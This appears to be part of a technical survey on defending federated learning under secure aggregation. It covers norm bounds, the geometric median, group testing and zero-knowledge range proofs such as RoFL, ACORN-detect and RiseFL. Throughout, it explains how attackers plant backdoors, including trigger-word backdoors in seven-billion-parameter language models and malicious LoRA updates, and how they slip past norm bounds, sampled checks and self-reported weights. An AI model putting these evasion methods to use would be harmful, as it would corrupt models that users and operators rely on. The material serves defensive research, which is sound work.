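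*FedGT* (2023) uses overlapping groups more sparingly, to identify the attackers. It borrows from group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. For example, nine clients can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with one secure sum for each row and each column. If only the sums for row 2 and column 3 look wrong, the attacker is the client where they cross. The server can remove that client and keep the other eight, whereas with disjoint groups of three it would have to remove two honest clients as well. The server can't work out any client's update from the six sums alone.

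Two attackers in different rows and columns would put four clients under suspicion, two of them innocent. The server must also recognise a bad group sum, which is hard if the attack is a subtle backdoor. FedGT identified malicious clients well on three image datasets in a cross-silo setting. Identifying them would be less useful if the clients were phones that took part only once.

Choosing a group size still means balancing robustness against privacy in more recent work. *SMTFL* (2025) regroups clients in every pass through the data and uses groups of three, partly because small groups make malicious clients easier to locate. If 5% of clients are malicious, about 86% of these groups contain none, but each client's update is hidden among only two others.

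*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) uses several aggregators and assigns each client to one of them by a public function of the round number, so no aggregator can choose its own members. A dishonest server that chose the groups could fill a real client's group with accomplices. The assignment protects clients from the aggregators but does not address group size. Because the schedule is public, malicious clients can also work out in advance which rounds will spread them over the most groups.

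### The geometric median by repeated sums

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, avoid small groups altogether. Every sum in their method, called RFA, covers all the clients in the round. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point z that minimises

α₁‖z − w₁‖ + … + αₙ‖z − wₙ‖

where wₖ is client k's vector and αₖ its usual weight. The average minimises squared distances, so a far-off point pulls hard on it. Here every point pulls equally hard however far away it is. If attackers hold a quarter of the total weight, the geometric median is never more than three times as far from the ideal model as the furthest honest client is. The protection lasts until they hold half.

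No single sum yields this point, but a classical method due to Weiszfeld approaches it through weighted averages:

1. The server sends out its current guess z.
2. Each client computes its own weight, βₖ = αₖ / max(ν, ‖z − wₖ‖), where ν is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Clients far from the guess get small weights.
3. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the βₖwₖ and the sum of the βₖ. It divides the first by the second to get the next guess.

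Suppose four honest clients hold (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an attacker holds (100, 0). The average is (20, 0). Starting from the average, three passes reduce the first coordinate to 5.90, 1.62 and then 0.74, approaching the geometric median at (0.58, 0). The geometric median would be the same if the attacker held (1,000,000, 0).

Three passes were enough in the experiments, so the method needs about three times as much communication as plain averaging. On handwritten characters from 1,000 writers, it beat averaging for a linear model when some clients trained on corrupted images, but the two did about equally well for neural networks. The difference was clearer when malicious clients chose their vectors to reverse the average, because plain averaging then diverged in almost every test.

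All this relies on the clients to compute their own weights, which the server can't check. In the example, the attacker's correct weight on the first pass is 1/80. If it claims a weight of 1, the next guess is 83.3 instead of 5.90. The attacker can also wait for the last pass and submit whatever vector moves the result where it wants, because that pass is an ordinary sum and Premise 1 applies to it in full.

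Pillutla and colleagues assume that even corrupted devices compute their weights correctly and keep their vectors fixed between passes. They state that no method built from repeated secure averages can withstand clients who break those rules. RFA therefore protects against broken sensors, bad data and people who feed false examples to an unmodified app, but someone who can rewrite the app can defeat it. The researchers suggest trusted hardware as a remedy.

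The protocol could compute the weights itself, but *Giskard* (2026), a paper on robust aggregation for large networks, notes that this requires distances and divisions, which are hard to compute efficiently on hidden values. Alternatively, the server can take the geometric median of group averages. It can see these averages, so it can compute the weights without the clients' help. This stops clients from lying but brings back the limit on group size.

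### Finding a median by counting

Giskard finds the coordinate-wise median by binary search, which also needs only sums over all clients. If five clients hold the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 39 for one parameter, the server first asks how many values are at most 32. Each client answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. The secure sum is 4, a majority, so the median is at most 32. The server then asks about 16, 8, 4, 2 and 3, and the six sums show that the median is 3. Clients can answer for every parameter at once, so a model with more parameters needs longer messages but no extra rounds.

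A client that lies with a 0 or a 1 shifts each count by one, which does little harm when there are many clients. But plain secure aggregation lets a client send any number. If the client holding 39 answers −3 to the first question, the count falls from 4 to 1, and the search moves above 32 and stays there. Counting is safe only if something forces every hidden answer to be 0 or 1.

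## What a norm bound stops and what it does not

Plain averaging is safer with limits on what clients may submit. The simplest limit is a norm bound, which caps the size of each client's update at B. It prevents an attacker from replacing the model by multiplying an update by 100.

Size usually means the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The update (3, 4) has an L2 norm of 5. If B is 1, an honest client clips this update by dividing it by 5 and sends (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction. Some systems instead limit the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. This lets an attacker send a larger update for the same B, because an update with a million entries equal to B has an L2 norm of 1,000B. Under secure aggregation, clients have to prove that their hidden updates are within the bound.

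### Small, honest and harmless updates

A norm bound guarantees that an update is small, but not that the client produced it by training honestly on its own data or that it is harmless to the model.

A dishonest update can be small enough to meet a norm bound. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a design that rewards participants for their contributions, gives the example of a participant who earns the reward by submitting an update that meets the bound but has almost no effect on the model.

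Clients that train honestly can still do harm if their data is poisoned. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter language models using ten clients that all followed the protocol. The attacker only planted examples in the clients' training data. With 10% of the examples poisoned, questions containing a trigger, such as the word "Firstly", produced the attacker's answer at least 93% of the time. With 2% poisoned, the success rate was still above 70%. No client scaled its update, so a bound loose enough for ordinary training would probably have let all of these updates through.

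A harmful change to a model can also be very small. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved this using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Suppose that altering each of m inputs by at most ε makes the model misclassify it. Then there is a change to the weights of one layer that makes the model misclassify the unaltered inputs, and the size of that change is at most

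ε√m / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's responses, a measure of how distinct its responses to different inputs are. The change has no effect on the layer's output for ordinary examples, and for the targeted inputs it reproduces the effect of altering them. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which is unrealistic for large datasets. It therefore shows how a small backdoor can exist, but it doesn't predict how small one would be in practice.

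### How far bounded attackers can move the model

Suppose k of the n clients in a round are malicious and the server takes a plain average. The sum of k vectors of length at most B has length at most kB. After the server divides by n, the malicious clients have shifted the average by at most

kB/n

compared with a round in which they send zeros. With 30 clients, one attacker and B = 4, the limit is 0.13. The attackers reach it by all sending the same vector of length B. (Compared with the average of the honest clients alone, the shift can be up to 2kB/n, because the attackers also dilute the honest updates.)

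The formula assumes that all clients have equal weight. Federated averaging normally gives more weight to clients with more data, and the server has to rely on the example counts they report. If 29 honest clients hold 100 examples each and an attacker claims 2,900, the attacker gets half the weight and can shift the average by B/2 instead of B/30. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, point out the same flaw in a defence that relies on self-reported example counts. The limit stays at kB/n only if the server weights clients equally. Capping the counts instead gives a looser limit.

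Larger rounds don't lower the bound on the expected shift. If a fraction a of all clients is malicious, k/n averages a, so the expected shift is at most aB per round. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, likewise found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to attacks on defended systems.

If the attackers keep pushing in the same direction, the shifts can add up over T rounds to TaB, which is 5B for 1% malicious clients and 500 rounds. According to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out from round to round. An attack that kept to one direction substantially increased the model's error, even though the attacker did not know the defence in use or the honest clients' data and models.

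Attackers can also combine their influence within a round. They need eight clients to get a combined update of length 30 past a bound of 4. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an existing attack that shrinks each colluder's update while preserving the sum. Its own experiments concern backdoors whose trigger, the pattern that activates them, is split among several malicious clients. In 875 paired training runs, most of the gain that other researchers had credited to splitting the trigger came from having more attackers, which raised success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In one set-up, a single attacker that struck four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers.

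Honest clients usually undo some of the damage. As a simplification, suppose the attackers push the model a distance s towards the backdoor each round, and honest training reverses a fraction c of the accumulated shift. The shift then levels off at s/c. If s is 0.03, it levels off at 0.06 when honest clients reverse half of it each round, but at 3 when they reverse 1%. A bound that stops one backdoor can therefore fail against another of the same size if honest clients have little data that contradicts the second backdoor.

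### Common and rare inputs

Lycklama and colleagues tested this difference. They trained one model to read handwritten digits (Federated-MNIST) and another to classify CIFAR-10 images. On each model, they tried one backdoor for inputs that are common in honest clients' data and another for inputs that are rare or absent there.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 3,383 | 100 |
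| Clients per round | 30 | 40 |
| Common-input backdoor | 7s read as 1s | Green cars classified as birds |
| Rare-input backdoor | European-style 7s read as 1s | Southwest Airlines planes classified as trucks |
| L2 bound that stopped single-round attacks | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Rare-input backdoor, one attacker in every round | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |
| Common-input backdoor, one attacker in every round | Below 10% success throughout | Below 10% success throughout |
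| Malicious share at which the common-input backdoor had passed 50% success | 26.7% (8 of 30) | 50% (20 of 40) |

The attackers knew the bound and used three methods designed to work within it. One pulled the model back after every training step so that the finished update would stay within the bound. Another changed only parameters that honest clients rarely update, which makes a backdoor last longer. The third simulated several future rounds and chose the update that would work best after those rounds. All three failed to insert a backdoor in a single round.

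An attacker present in every round did better, but only with rare inputs. Honest clients keep training the model on ordinary 7s, which counteracts an attack on those images. Hardly any honest clients have European-style 7s, so the attacker's small contributions build up. The digit model also learned to label images of random noise as the attacker wanted, almost perfectly and in under 100 rounds.

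An attacker can add a small pixel pattern to common inputs instead of finding naturally rare ones. When Lycklama and colleagues did this, backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85% on digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. This kind of backdoor works only if the attacker can alter the input when the model is in use, which is easy if the attacker uploads the image but much harder if someone else takes the photograph.

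Under a norm bound, attackers also gain less from constructing their updates directly. As the number of malicious clients grew, clients that trained normally on mislabelled examples reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of clients that constructed their updates. No check on how a client trained would stop the attack with mislabelled examples, because those clients train normally.

Lycklama and colleagues argue that a norm bound can't stop rare-input attacks without also preventing the model from learning about unusual data. An honest client whose handwriting nobody else shares affects the model as an attacker does, by repeatedly pushing it towards something the other clients' data doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues saw this problem with Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. When they gave an honest client 588 correctly labelled photographs of another airline's planes,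 Krum kept rejecting the client's updates as too different, and the model classified those planes poorly.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, concluded that norm bounds considerably limit known backdoor attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues went further and judged them sufficient to protect large deployments from untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues, on the other hand, inserted backdoors despite a norm bound. The three groups were testing different attacks:

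| Study | Attacker's aim | Malicious clients | Result under a norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s | 1 of 30 in every round | Stopped by a bound of 3, but not by 5 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lower accuracy in general | Up to 1% of all clients | Accuracy fell by less than 1 point |
| Wang and colleagues | Cause errors on inputs missing from honest clients' data | One attacker every ten rounds | Backdoor succeeded |

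Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, so honest training worked against the backdoor. They also acknowledged that a stronger attack might exist within the bound, especially if an attacker could plan over several rounds.

An untargeted attack is even harder, because all honest data counteracts it. Shejwalkar and colleagues let their attackers know the bound and scale updates to match it. With 0.1% of clients malicious, 5,000 rounds of continuous poisoning reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. Attacks became effective only when about 10% of clients were malicious. Norm bounding protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, with much less computation. However, their main measure compares the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training with and without the attack, so it could miss later damage.

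Wang and colleagues chose inputs for which honest clients had almost no data to counteract the attack. In one case, attackers trained a tweet classifier to label positive comments about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Training on the mislabelled examples was enough to get past a norm bound. The attack weakened as honest clients received more of the same examples with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

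Even a rare-input attack takes time, and how much depends on the share of malicious clients. In the digit experiment of Lycklama and colleagues, an attack with one malicious client in 30 took 75 rounds to reach 50% success. If progress is proportional to the share of attackers and the backdoor doesn't fade between attacks, the same attack would take about 250 rounds with 1% malicious clients and 25,000 with 0.01%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for attackers who fully control the devices they use. They point out that for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, the 25% share assumed in some research would mean 250 million phones.

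These estimates make norm bounds look much more useful for phones than for small groups of organisations. If one of ten hospitals is malicious, it makes up 10% of the participants in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely because the organisations have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. If so, the contracts and software protect the model, and the norm bound adds little.

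### Choosing the bound

The right value of B depends on the model, the training settings and the data. In the digit experiment of Sun and colleagues, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds, and a bound of 3 had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment on other data and found that backdoor accuracy was still 60–70% on Reddit comments with a bound of 10, and about 43% on a collection of tweets with a bound of 15.

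If the bound is too loose, attackers can scale their updates enough to insert a backdoor. This happened in tests by Lycklama and colleagues with bounds of 10 for digits and 30 for CIFAR-10. If the bound is too tight, honest clients must clip away most of what they learned. Bounds of 0.1 and 1.0 slowed training unnecessarily. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping tightly enough to stop their backdoor, combined with heavy noise, greatly reduced accuracy on the model's main task.

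A fixed bound also tends to become too loose, because honest updates shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set a new bound in each round. Every client reports the norm of its update, and the server sets B to 1.5 times the median report. Suppose four honest clients report 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and an attacker reports 1,000. The median is 0.6, so B is 0.9, whereas the mean is about 200. Clients don't have to prove that their reports are true, because the median can tolerate false reports from up to half of them.

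The factor of 1.5 leaves room for honest updates that are somewhat longer than usual. If the server used the median itself, about half the clients would exceed the bound. *SABRE-FL* (2025), a paper on defending a form of federated fine-tuning, does include norm bounding at the median among the defences it compares. In the tests by Lycklama and colleagues, the factor of 1.5 gave bounds between 0.24 and 0.86 for digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for CIFAR-10. These bounds stopped the common-input backdoors without slowing training. The factor still needs tuning for each task, but it depends less on the model than a fixed bound does.

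### Newer attacks and larger models

Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used small models. More recent results are less favourable to norm bounds. Fenaux and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one of them malicious. This client scaled each of its updates to exactly length B. The backdoor worked 90% of the time, compared with almost 100% without a defence, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 88%. The researchers report that a single attacker succeeded at every bound that left the model usable. They assumed an attacker who sees all the honest updates in advance, but this attack requires knowing only B.

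Lycklama and colleagues had found that two attackers among 40 clients, also 5%, had little success with a common-input backdoor on the same dataset. The type of backdoor may explain the difference. Fenaux and colleagues give a white square in the corner of an image as an example of a trigger, and inputs with an added pattern like that are rare. They also used a different network.

They propose combining a defence against large updates with fine-tuning on clean data, which removes weakly embedded backdoors. The server fine-tunes the model after aggregation, so this step works with secure aggregation. It needs clean data, and their standard set was 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data. Fine-tuning alone failed against a single attacker. The three combinations that withstood every attack paired fine-tuning with Krum or one of two other methods that compare individual updates, which the server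 can't do under secure aggregation.

Evidence on large language models is mostly indirect. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The attackers enlarged their updates by a factor of only 1.2, so a bound of 1.5 times the median might not have affected them. The researchers tested several defences, including FLAME, which discards updates with unusual directions, clips the rest to the median norm and adds noise. In tests where a trigger made LLaMA2-7B-Chat refuse requests, five attacks succeeded 40–91% of the time without a defence and 39–89% with FLAME. The researchers' own method, which looks for clients whose updates point in suspiciously similar directions, reduced this to 0–18%, but it too requires access to individual updates.

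The share of affected clients still matters for models of this size. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, every client followed the protocol. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one client in ten held poisoned data and more than 60% of the time when four in ten did. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested a norm bound by itself.

Large models are usually fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which creates a further problem. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to those weights. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this reduces the number of trained parameters from 6.7 billion to about 17 million. Many federated systems check and average the two matrices separately, although only their product affects the model.

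The limit of kB/n holds for each matrix, but the effect on the model also depends on how large the matrices already are. Suppose each matrix is a single number and attackers can raise each by 0.1. If both numbers are 1, the product rises by 0.21, from 1 to 1.21. If both are 5, it rises by 1.01, from 25 to 26.01.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, built an attack on such systems in which each matrix looks normal but their product is harmful. The malicious clients don't need to coordinate, and their effect accumulates over rounds. In a test on ChatGLM-6B, the attack raised the average number of grammar errors from 3.9 to 13.3. A server could block this attack by limiting the size of the combined change. Under secure aggregation, though, each client would then have to prove that the product of two hidden matrices is small, which is more complicated than proving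 that one hidden vector is short.

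## Proving that a hidden update is small

Under secure aggregation, a norm bound works only if each client proves that it has obeyed it. Suppose client i has the update xᵢ, rounded to whole numbers, and hides it by adding the masks, which total sᵢ. It sends yᵢ, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime q. The client has to prove that it knows an xᵢ and an sᵢ for which

yᵢ = xᵢ + sᵢ (mod q) and ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ B

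The clients must also jointly show that s₁ + … + sₙ equals s, the total mask that the server will subtract. Otherwise, the client that sent 19 instead of 77 in the earlier example could truthfully prove that its input was 30 and still spoil the sum.

A client could instead prove that it derived each of its masks correctly. But it would have to run the key agreement and the pseudorandom generator inside the proof, which both Lycklama et al. and Bell et al. consider far too computationally demanding. Checking the total is enough, because the server still gets the right sum if two malicious clients use wrong masks whose errors cancel.

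### RoFL: a commitment for every entry

RoFL, the system of Lycklama and colleagues, replaces each masked entry with a commitment. It uses a mathematical group with two public elements, g and h. Computing gʷ from w is easy, but in a large enough group nobody knows a feasible way to recover w from gʷ. This is the discrete logarithm problem. For an entry w and a mask r, the client sends the pair

(gʷhʳ, gʳ)

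which is called an ElGamal commitment. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the server can add up entries without seeing them.

A small example uses g = 2 and h = 3, with multiplication modulo 23. The powers of both numbers repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11.

| | Entry w | Mask r | gʷhʳ | gʳ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Client 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
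| Combined | 3 | 12, or 1 modulo 11 | 6 × 4 = 1 | 9 × 13 = 2 |

The server sees only the last two columns. Secure aggregation then gives it the total mask, 1. The server checks that g¹ matches the 2 in the last column, which shows that the masks add up correctly. To remove the mask, it divides the 1 in the second-to-last column by h¹ = 3, which gives 8 modulo 23. Since 8 = 2³, the entries add up to 3. If client 1 had used the mask 6 instead of 5, the last column would have been 4, and the server would have abandoned the round.

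To get from 8 to 3, the server must solve a discrete logarithm. It can do this even in a large group because the sum of the entries is small, perhaps a 32-bit number. The masks are far too large to find in the same way. Each client also proves that it used the same r in both halves of the pair, because otherwise the check on the last column would not cover the mask in the first half.

The client must then show that each committed entry lies within a permitted range. RoFL does this with Bulletproofs, a general-purpose proof system with an efficient method for ranges. For example, to prove that 5 lies between 0 and 7, a client shows that the number can be written with three binary digits, 1, 0 and 1. Each digit x must satisfy x(x − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. The verifier supplies random multipliers that merge all these equations into one, which a client with even one bad digit has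 almost no chance of satisfying. The client then proves the merged equation by repeatedly halving the vectors in it, so the proof grows only with the logarithm of their length. For 262,144 entries of eight bits, the range proof consists of 46 group elements, or about 1.5 KB.

The commitments take up much more space. Lycklama and colleagues report 524 KB of commitments for 8,192 entries, or 64 bytes per entry. The proofs that both halves use the same r add another 128 bytes per entry. An update of 262,144 entries therefore takes about 51 MB, 48 times its unprotected size.

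The steps above bound the largest entry, the L∞ norm. For an L2 bound, the client also commits to the square of every entry and proves that each square matches its entry. The server multiplies these commitments to get a commitment to the sum of the squares, and the client proves that this sum is below B². This raises the total to 75 MB.

### When a long vector looks short

A sum of squares modulo q can be small even when the true sum is large. With q = 101, the vector (10, 1) has squared norm 100 + 1 = 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so it passes any bound. So does every multiple of it, such as (20, 2), whose squared norm is 404, or four times 101. A much larger modulus doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can choose most of an update's entries freely and then set the last few to make the total small modulo q.

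An L2 proof therefore needs a separate check that nothing has wrapped around. RoFL requires every entry to be less than B. This excludes no honest clients, since a vector with a larger entry would break the L2 bound anyway. With B = 3, the vector (10, 1) fails because of the 10. The squares of two entries below 3 add up to at most 18, so the sum can't reach 101. In real systems, the squares of 262,144 entries of 16 bits add up to less than 2⁵⁰, far below q, which is about 2²⁵².

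### ACORN-detect: one commitment for the whole update

ACORN-detect, by Bell and colleagues, keeps the ordinary masked update and attaches a commitment to the entire vector:

C = g₀ʳ g₁ˣ¹ g₂ˣ² …

with a different public element for each entry. C occupies 256 bits however long the update is.

The system also packs several entries into each number it masks. Suppose one client has the entries 12, 7 and 30 and another has 5, 11 and 20. They can pack these as 120730 and 051120, which add up to 171850, and the server can read off the three sums as 17, 18 and 50. With 500 clients and 16-bit entries, ten entries fit into one 32-byte number. But if the second client's middle entry were 195 instead of 11, the total would be 190250, because the excess would carry over and change the first sum from 17 to 19. Packing is safe only if every client proves that its entries are within range.

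Commitments to single digits would undo the savings, so ACORN-detect proves ranges with sums of squares instead. A whole-number entry x lies between 0 and 7 exactly when x(7 − x) is not negative. In that case, 4x(7 − x) + 1 is always a sum of three squares, which the client can find quickly. If x = 5, the result is 4 × 10 + 1 = 41 = 4² + 4² + 3². If x = 9, the result is −71, which cannot be a sum of squares because it is negative.

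But −71 is the same as 30 modulo 101, and 30 equals 5² + 2² + 1², so the entry 9 would pass. The client therefore also has to show that none of the numbers involved is large enough to wrap around.

Random projections can show that no number in the update is large enough to wrap around the modulus. The verifier's randomness gives each number a coefficient of 0 with probability 1/2, or of 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each, and the client proves that the resulting total is small. Suppose one number z is far too large. Whatever the other coefficients are, the three possible totals differ by at least the size of z, so at most one of them can be small, and the client passes with probability at most 1/2. After 128 independent projections, that probability is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The test may accept numbers millions of times over the intended limit, but with a modulus of about 2²⁵² these are still far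 too small to wrap around, and the equation with the squares enforces the exact limit.

The L2 version works similarly. Projections establish a loose bound on the update's length, and the client then shows that B² minus the squared length is a sum of four squares, which is possible only if the difference isn't negative.

To check the masks, each client commits to its own total mask as a vector. The server multiplies these commitments and divides out the total mask s. If the masks add up to s, everything cancels except a power of one public element, and the clients together know the exponent because each knows its own share of it. Each client uses its share to answer a random challenge from the server, which adds up the answers. If the masks don't add up to s, something else is left over, and the clients can't produce answers that pass. The clients don't have to contact each other, but a failed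 check doesn't reveal who caused it. The server can only abandon the round, unless it removes the culprit using one of the methods in the next section.

### RiseFL: measuring length with random vectors

Proofs in RoFL and ACORN-detect cover every entry of an update, so they take longer for longer updates. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RiseFL, a system in which most of the proof concerns a fixed number of random measurements.

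1. The client commits to its update u, using a single secret number r to hide all the entries. It splits r into shares for the other clients, along with a public check value that lets them confirm that the shares are consistent.
2. Once the client can no longer change u, it receives k random vectors a₁, …, aₖ, whose entries follow a normal distribution.
3. The client commits to the k dot products ⟨aₜ, u⟩ and proves that their squares add up to at most B²γ, where γ is a constant. It also proves that each dot product is small enough not to wrap around when squared.
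4. The clients add up their shares of the secret numbers of everyone who passed. This gives the server the total secret, which it uses to unlock the sum of the updates.

The check works because the dot product of u with a random normal vector has a variance equal to the squared length of u. The sum of the k squares, divided by ‖u‖², therefore follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. The designers choose γ so that an honest client fails with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸.

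The price is a blurred boundary. An update of length cB passes if a chi-square value comes out below γ/c². With the 1,000 random vectors used in the experiments, and ignoring rounding, γ is about 1,700, which gives these probabilities:

| Length of the update | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| B or less | Practically 100% |
| 1.2B | Over 99.9% |
| 1.3B | 57% |
| 1.4B | About 0.1% |
| 1.5B | About one in a billion |

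An attacker can therefore exceed the bound by about 20% with almost no risk. The server can compensate by setting B slightly lower, but this clips honest updates more.

The server can also use the same technique to require that an update lie within a certain distance of a public vector, or point in roughly the same direction as one. The second condition resembles FLTrust's trust scores, except that the client passes or fails instead of receiving a weight.

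### Checking only some of the entries

Another way to save work is to check a random sample of entries. *zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) combines this with the grouping method described earlier. For every parameter, the server takes the median of the random groups' averages and sets a permitted distance from it, based on the spread of the averages. Each client then proves, for a random sample of parameters, that its values are within this distance and that it masked them correctly. The server drops clients that fail and runs secure aggregation again with the rest.

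If an update has l entries, a fraction f of them is out of range, and the server checks q at random, then it catches the client with probability

1 − C(l(1 − f), q) / C(l, q)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a model with 60,000 parameters, about 530 checks give a 99.5% chance of catching a client that has altered 1% of them. Ghodsi and colleagues report less than a second of computation per client for a network with 273,000 parameters.

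If the attacker alters just one entry, the formula reduces to q/l, so checking 530 of 60,000 entries catches the change less than 1% of the time.

RoFL has an optional mode of this kind for the L∞ norm, with stricter settings. It assumes that a successful attack needs at least 0.5% of entries to be out of range, and it misses such an attack with probability at most one in 100 million. For 262,144 entries, this takes about 3,700 checks. These checks catch a single altered entry 1.4% of the time, so an attacker could expect to go undetected for about 70 rounds.

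Lycklama and colleagues defend the 0.5% assumption with experiments. In an ordinary model-replacement attack on the digit classifier, 81.8% of the malicious update's entries were out of range. They also tested an attacker who enlarged only the biggest entries and clipped the others to the bound. On CIFAR-10, this attack always worked if the attacker enlarged at least 10% of the entries, worked less than half the time at 5% and failed completely at 2%. The attacker also needed to enlarge more than 2% of the entries on the digit classifier.

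These results cover two backdoors and one way of choosing which entries to enlarge, so they provide little evidence about attacks that make a single entry enormous. For each class, a classifier usually has an adjustable number, called a bias, that raises the class's score whatever the input. An attacker who makes the bias for "bird" large enough causes the classifier to label every image a bird. RoFL's server can decode sums of up to about 32 bits, so one unchecked entry can exceed an eight-bit limit by a factor of millions. Bell and colleagues make the same objection to zPROBE, that a large change to one or a few entries can corrupt a model. The server would notice such crude damage when it tested the model, but the training round would already be wasted.

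Sampling is also useless for RoFL's L2 bound, because one unchecked entry can make the whole sum of squares wrap around.

Random projections are also probabilistic, but they don't have this weakness, because every projection in RiseFL includes every entry of the update. An update with one entry of 100B has a length of at least 100B, and the check catches it as reliably as if the attacker had spread the same length over the whole vector.

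### What the proofs cost

Bell and colleagues compared how much data each client sends under an L∞ bound. Their comparison includes EIFFeL, an earlier system in which clients distribute pieces of their updates and check one another's.

| | 100 clients, 10,000 entries | 1,000 clients, about 262,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
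| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| RoFL | Over 2 MB (extrapolated) | Over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB (extrapolated) |

For the longer vector, ACORN-detect's proofs add only 2 KB to the traffic of ordinary secure aggregation. The number of clients barely affects the load on each client in ACORN-detect or RoFL, while EIFFeL's traffic grows with the square of that number.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. The developers of each system measured these times on their own hardware, so only large differences mean much:

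| System and norm | Entries | Client time | Server time | Sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, L2 | 262,000 | 157 s | 19–20 s per client | 75 MB |
| RoFL, L∞ | 262,000 | 154 s | 19 s per client | 51 MB |
| RoFL, L∞ with sampling | 262,000 | 9 s | 3 s per client | 51 MB |
| ACORN-detect, L∞ | 262,000 | 76 s | 143 s for 500 clients | 0.84 MB |
| RiseFL, L2 | 100,000 | 9.3 s | 219 s for 100 clients | 3.5 MB |
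| RiseFL, L2 | 1,000,000 | 79 s | 1,338 s for 100 clients | 31 MB |

RoFL's client times come from a 16-processor cloud machine. On a two-processor machine, the L2 proof took 514 seconds. At 19 seconds per client, a round with 1,000 clients would need over five hours of server time, although the server can divide the work among machines. It can also check one round's proofs while clients train for the next. If it finds a violation, it discards the new round and restores the earlier model. Overlapping the work made training 39% faster on one task and 18% on another.

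ACORN-detect's server is much faster because it checks all the clients' proofs in one batch. The client times come from a single thread on a laptop. A Pixel 6 Pro phone took about three times as long, so an update with 262,000 entries would take it nearly four minutes in every round.

The time a client spends on the proof matters less when training takes longer. With ACORN-detect's L2 proof, a round for an image classifier with 273,000 parameters took a client 100 seconds instead of 21. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, the time less than doubled, from 285 seconds to 520, because each client spent so long on training. For a small image classifier that trained in under a second, the time rose 21-fold.

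Shorter proofs exist, but they take longer to produce. Groth16, a widely used system, can prove a bound on 8,192 entries in 192 bytes, compared with 1,050 KB for RoFL. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a client took 610 seconds to produce the Groth16 proof but 5.5 seconds to produce RoFL's. Groth16 also requires a trusted setup, a preparatory step that someone must carry out honestly.

A server can instead reduce the number of values in each update. RoFL restricted training to a random subspace, so clients adjusted 40,000 numbers rather than 273,000 parameters. The restriction preserves L2 norms, so the same bound applies. It reduced the time for a round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

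### RiseFL's claimed speed-ups

Zhu and colleagues state that RiseFL is up to 28 times faster for clients than ACORN, 53 times faster than RoFL and 164 times faster than EIFFeL. They ran all four systems with 100 clients and measured how many seconds each client needed:

| Parameters | RiseFL | ACORN | RoFL | EIFFeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 161 |
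| 100,000 | 9.3 | 261 | 502 | 1,536 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.3 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The advertised figures are for a model with 100,000 parameters. With 1,000 parameters, RiseFL is less than twice as fast as ACORN, because it has to handle 1,000 random vectors however small the model is.

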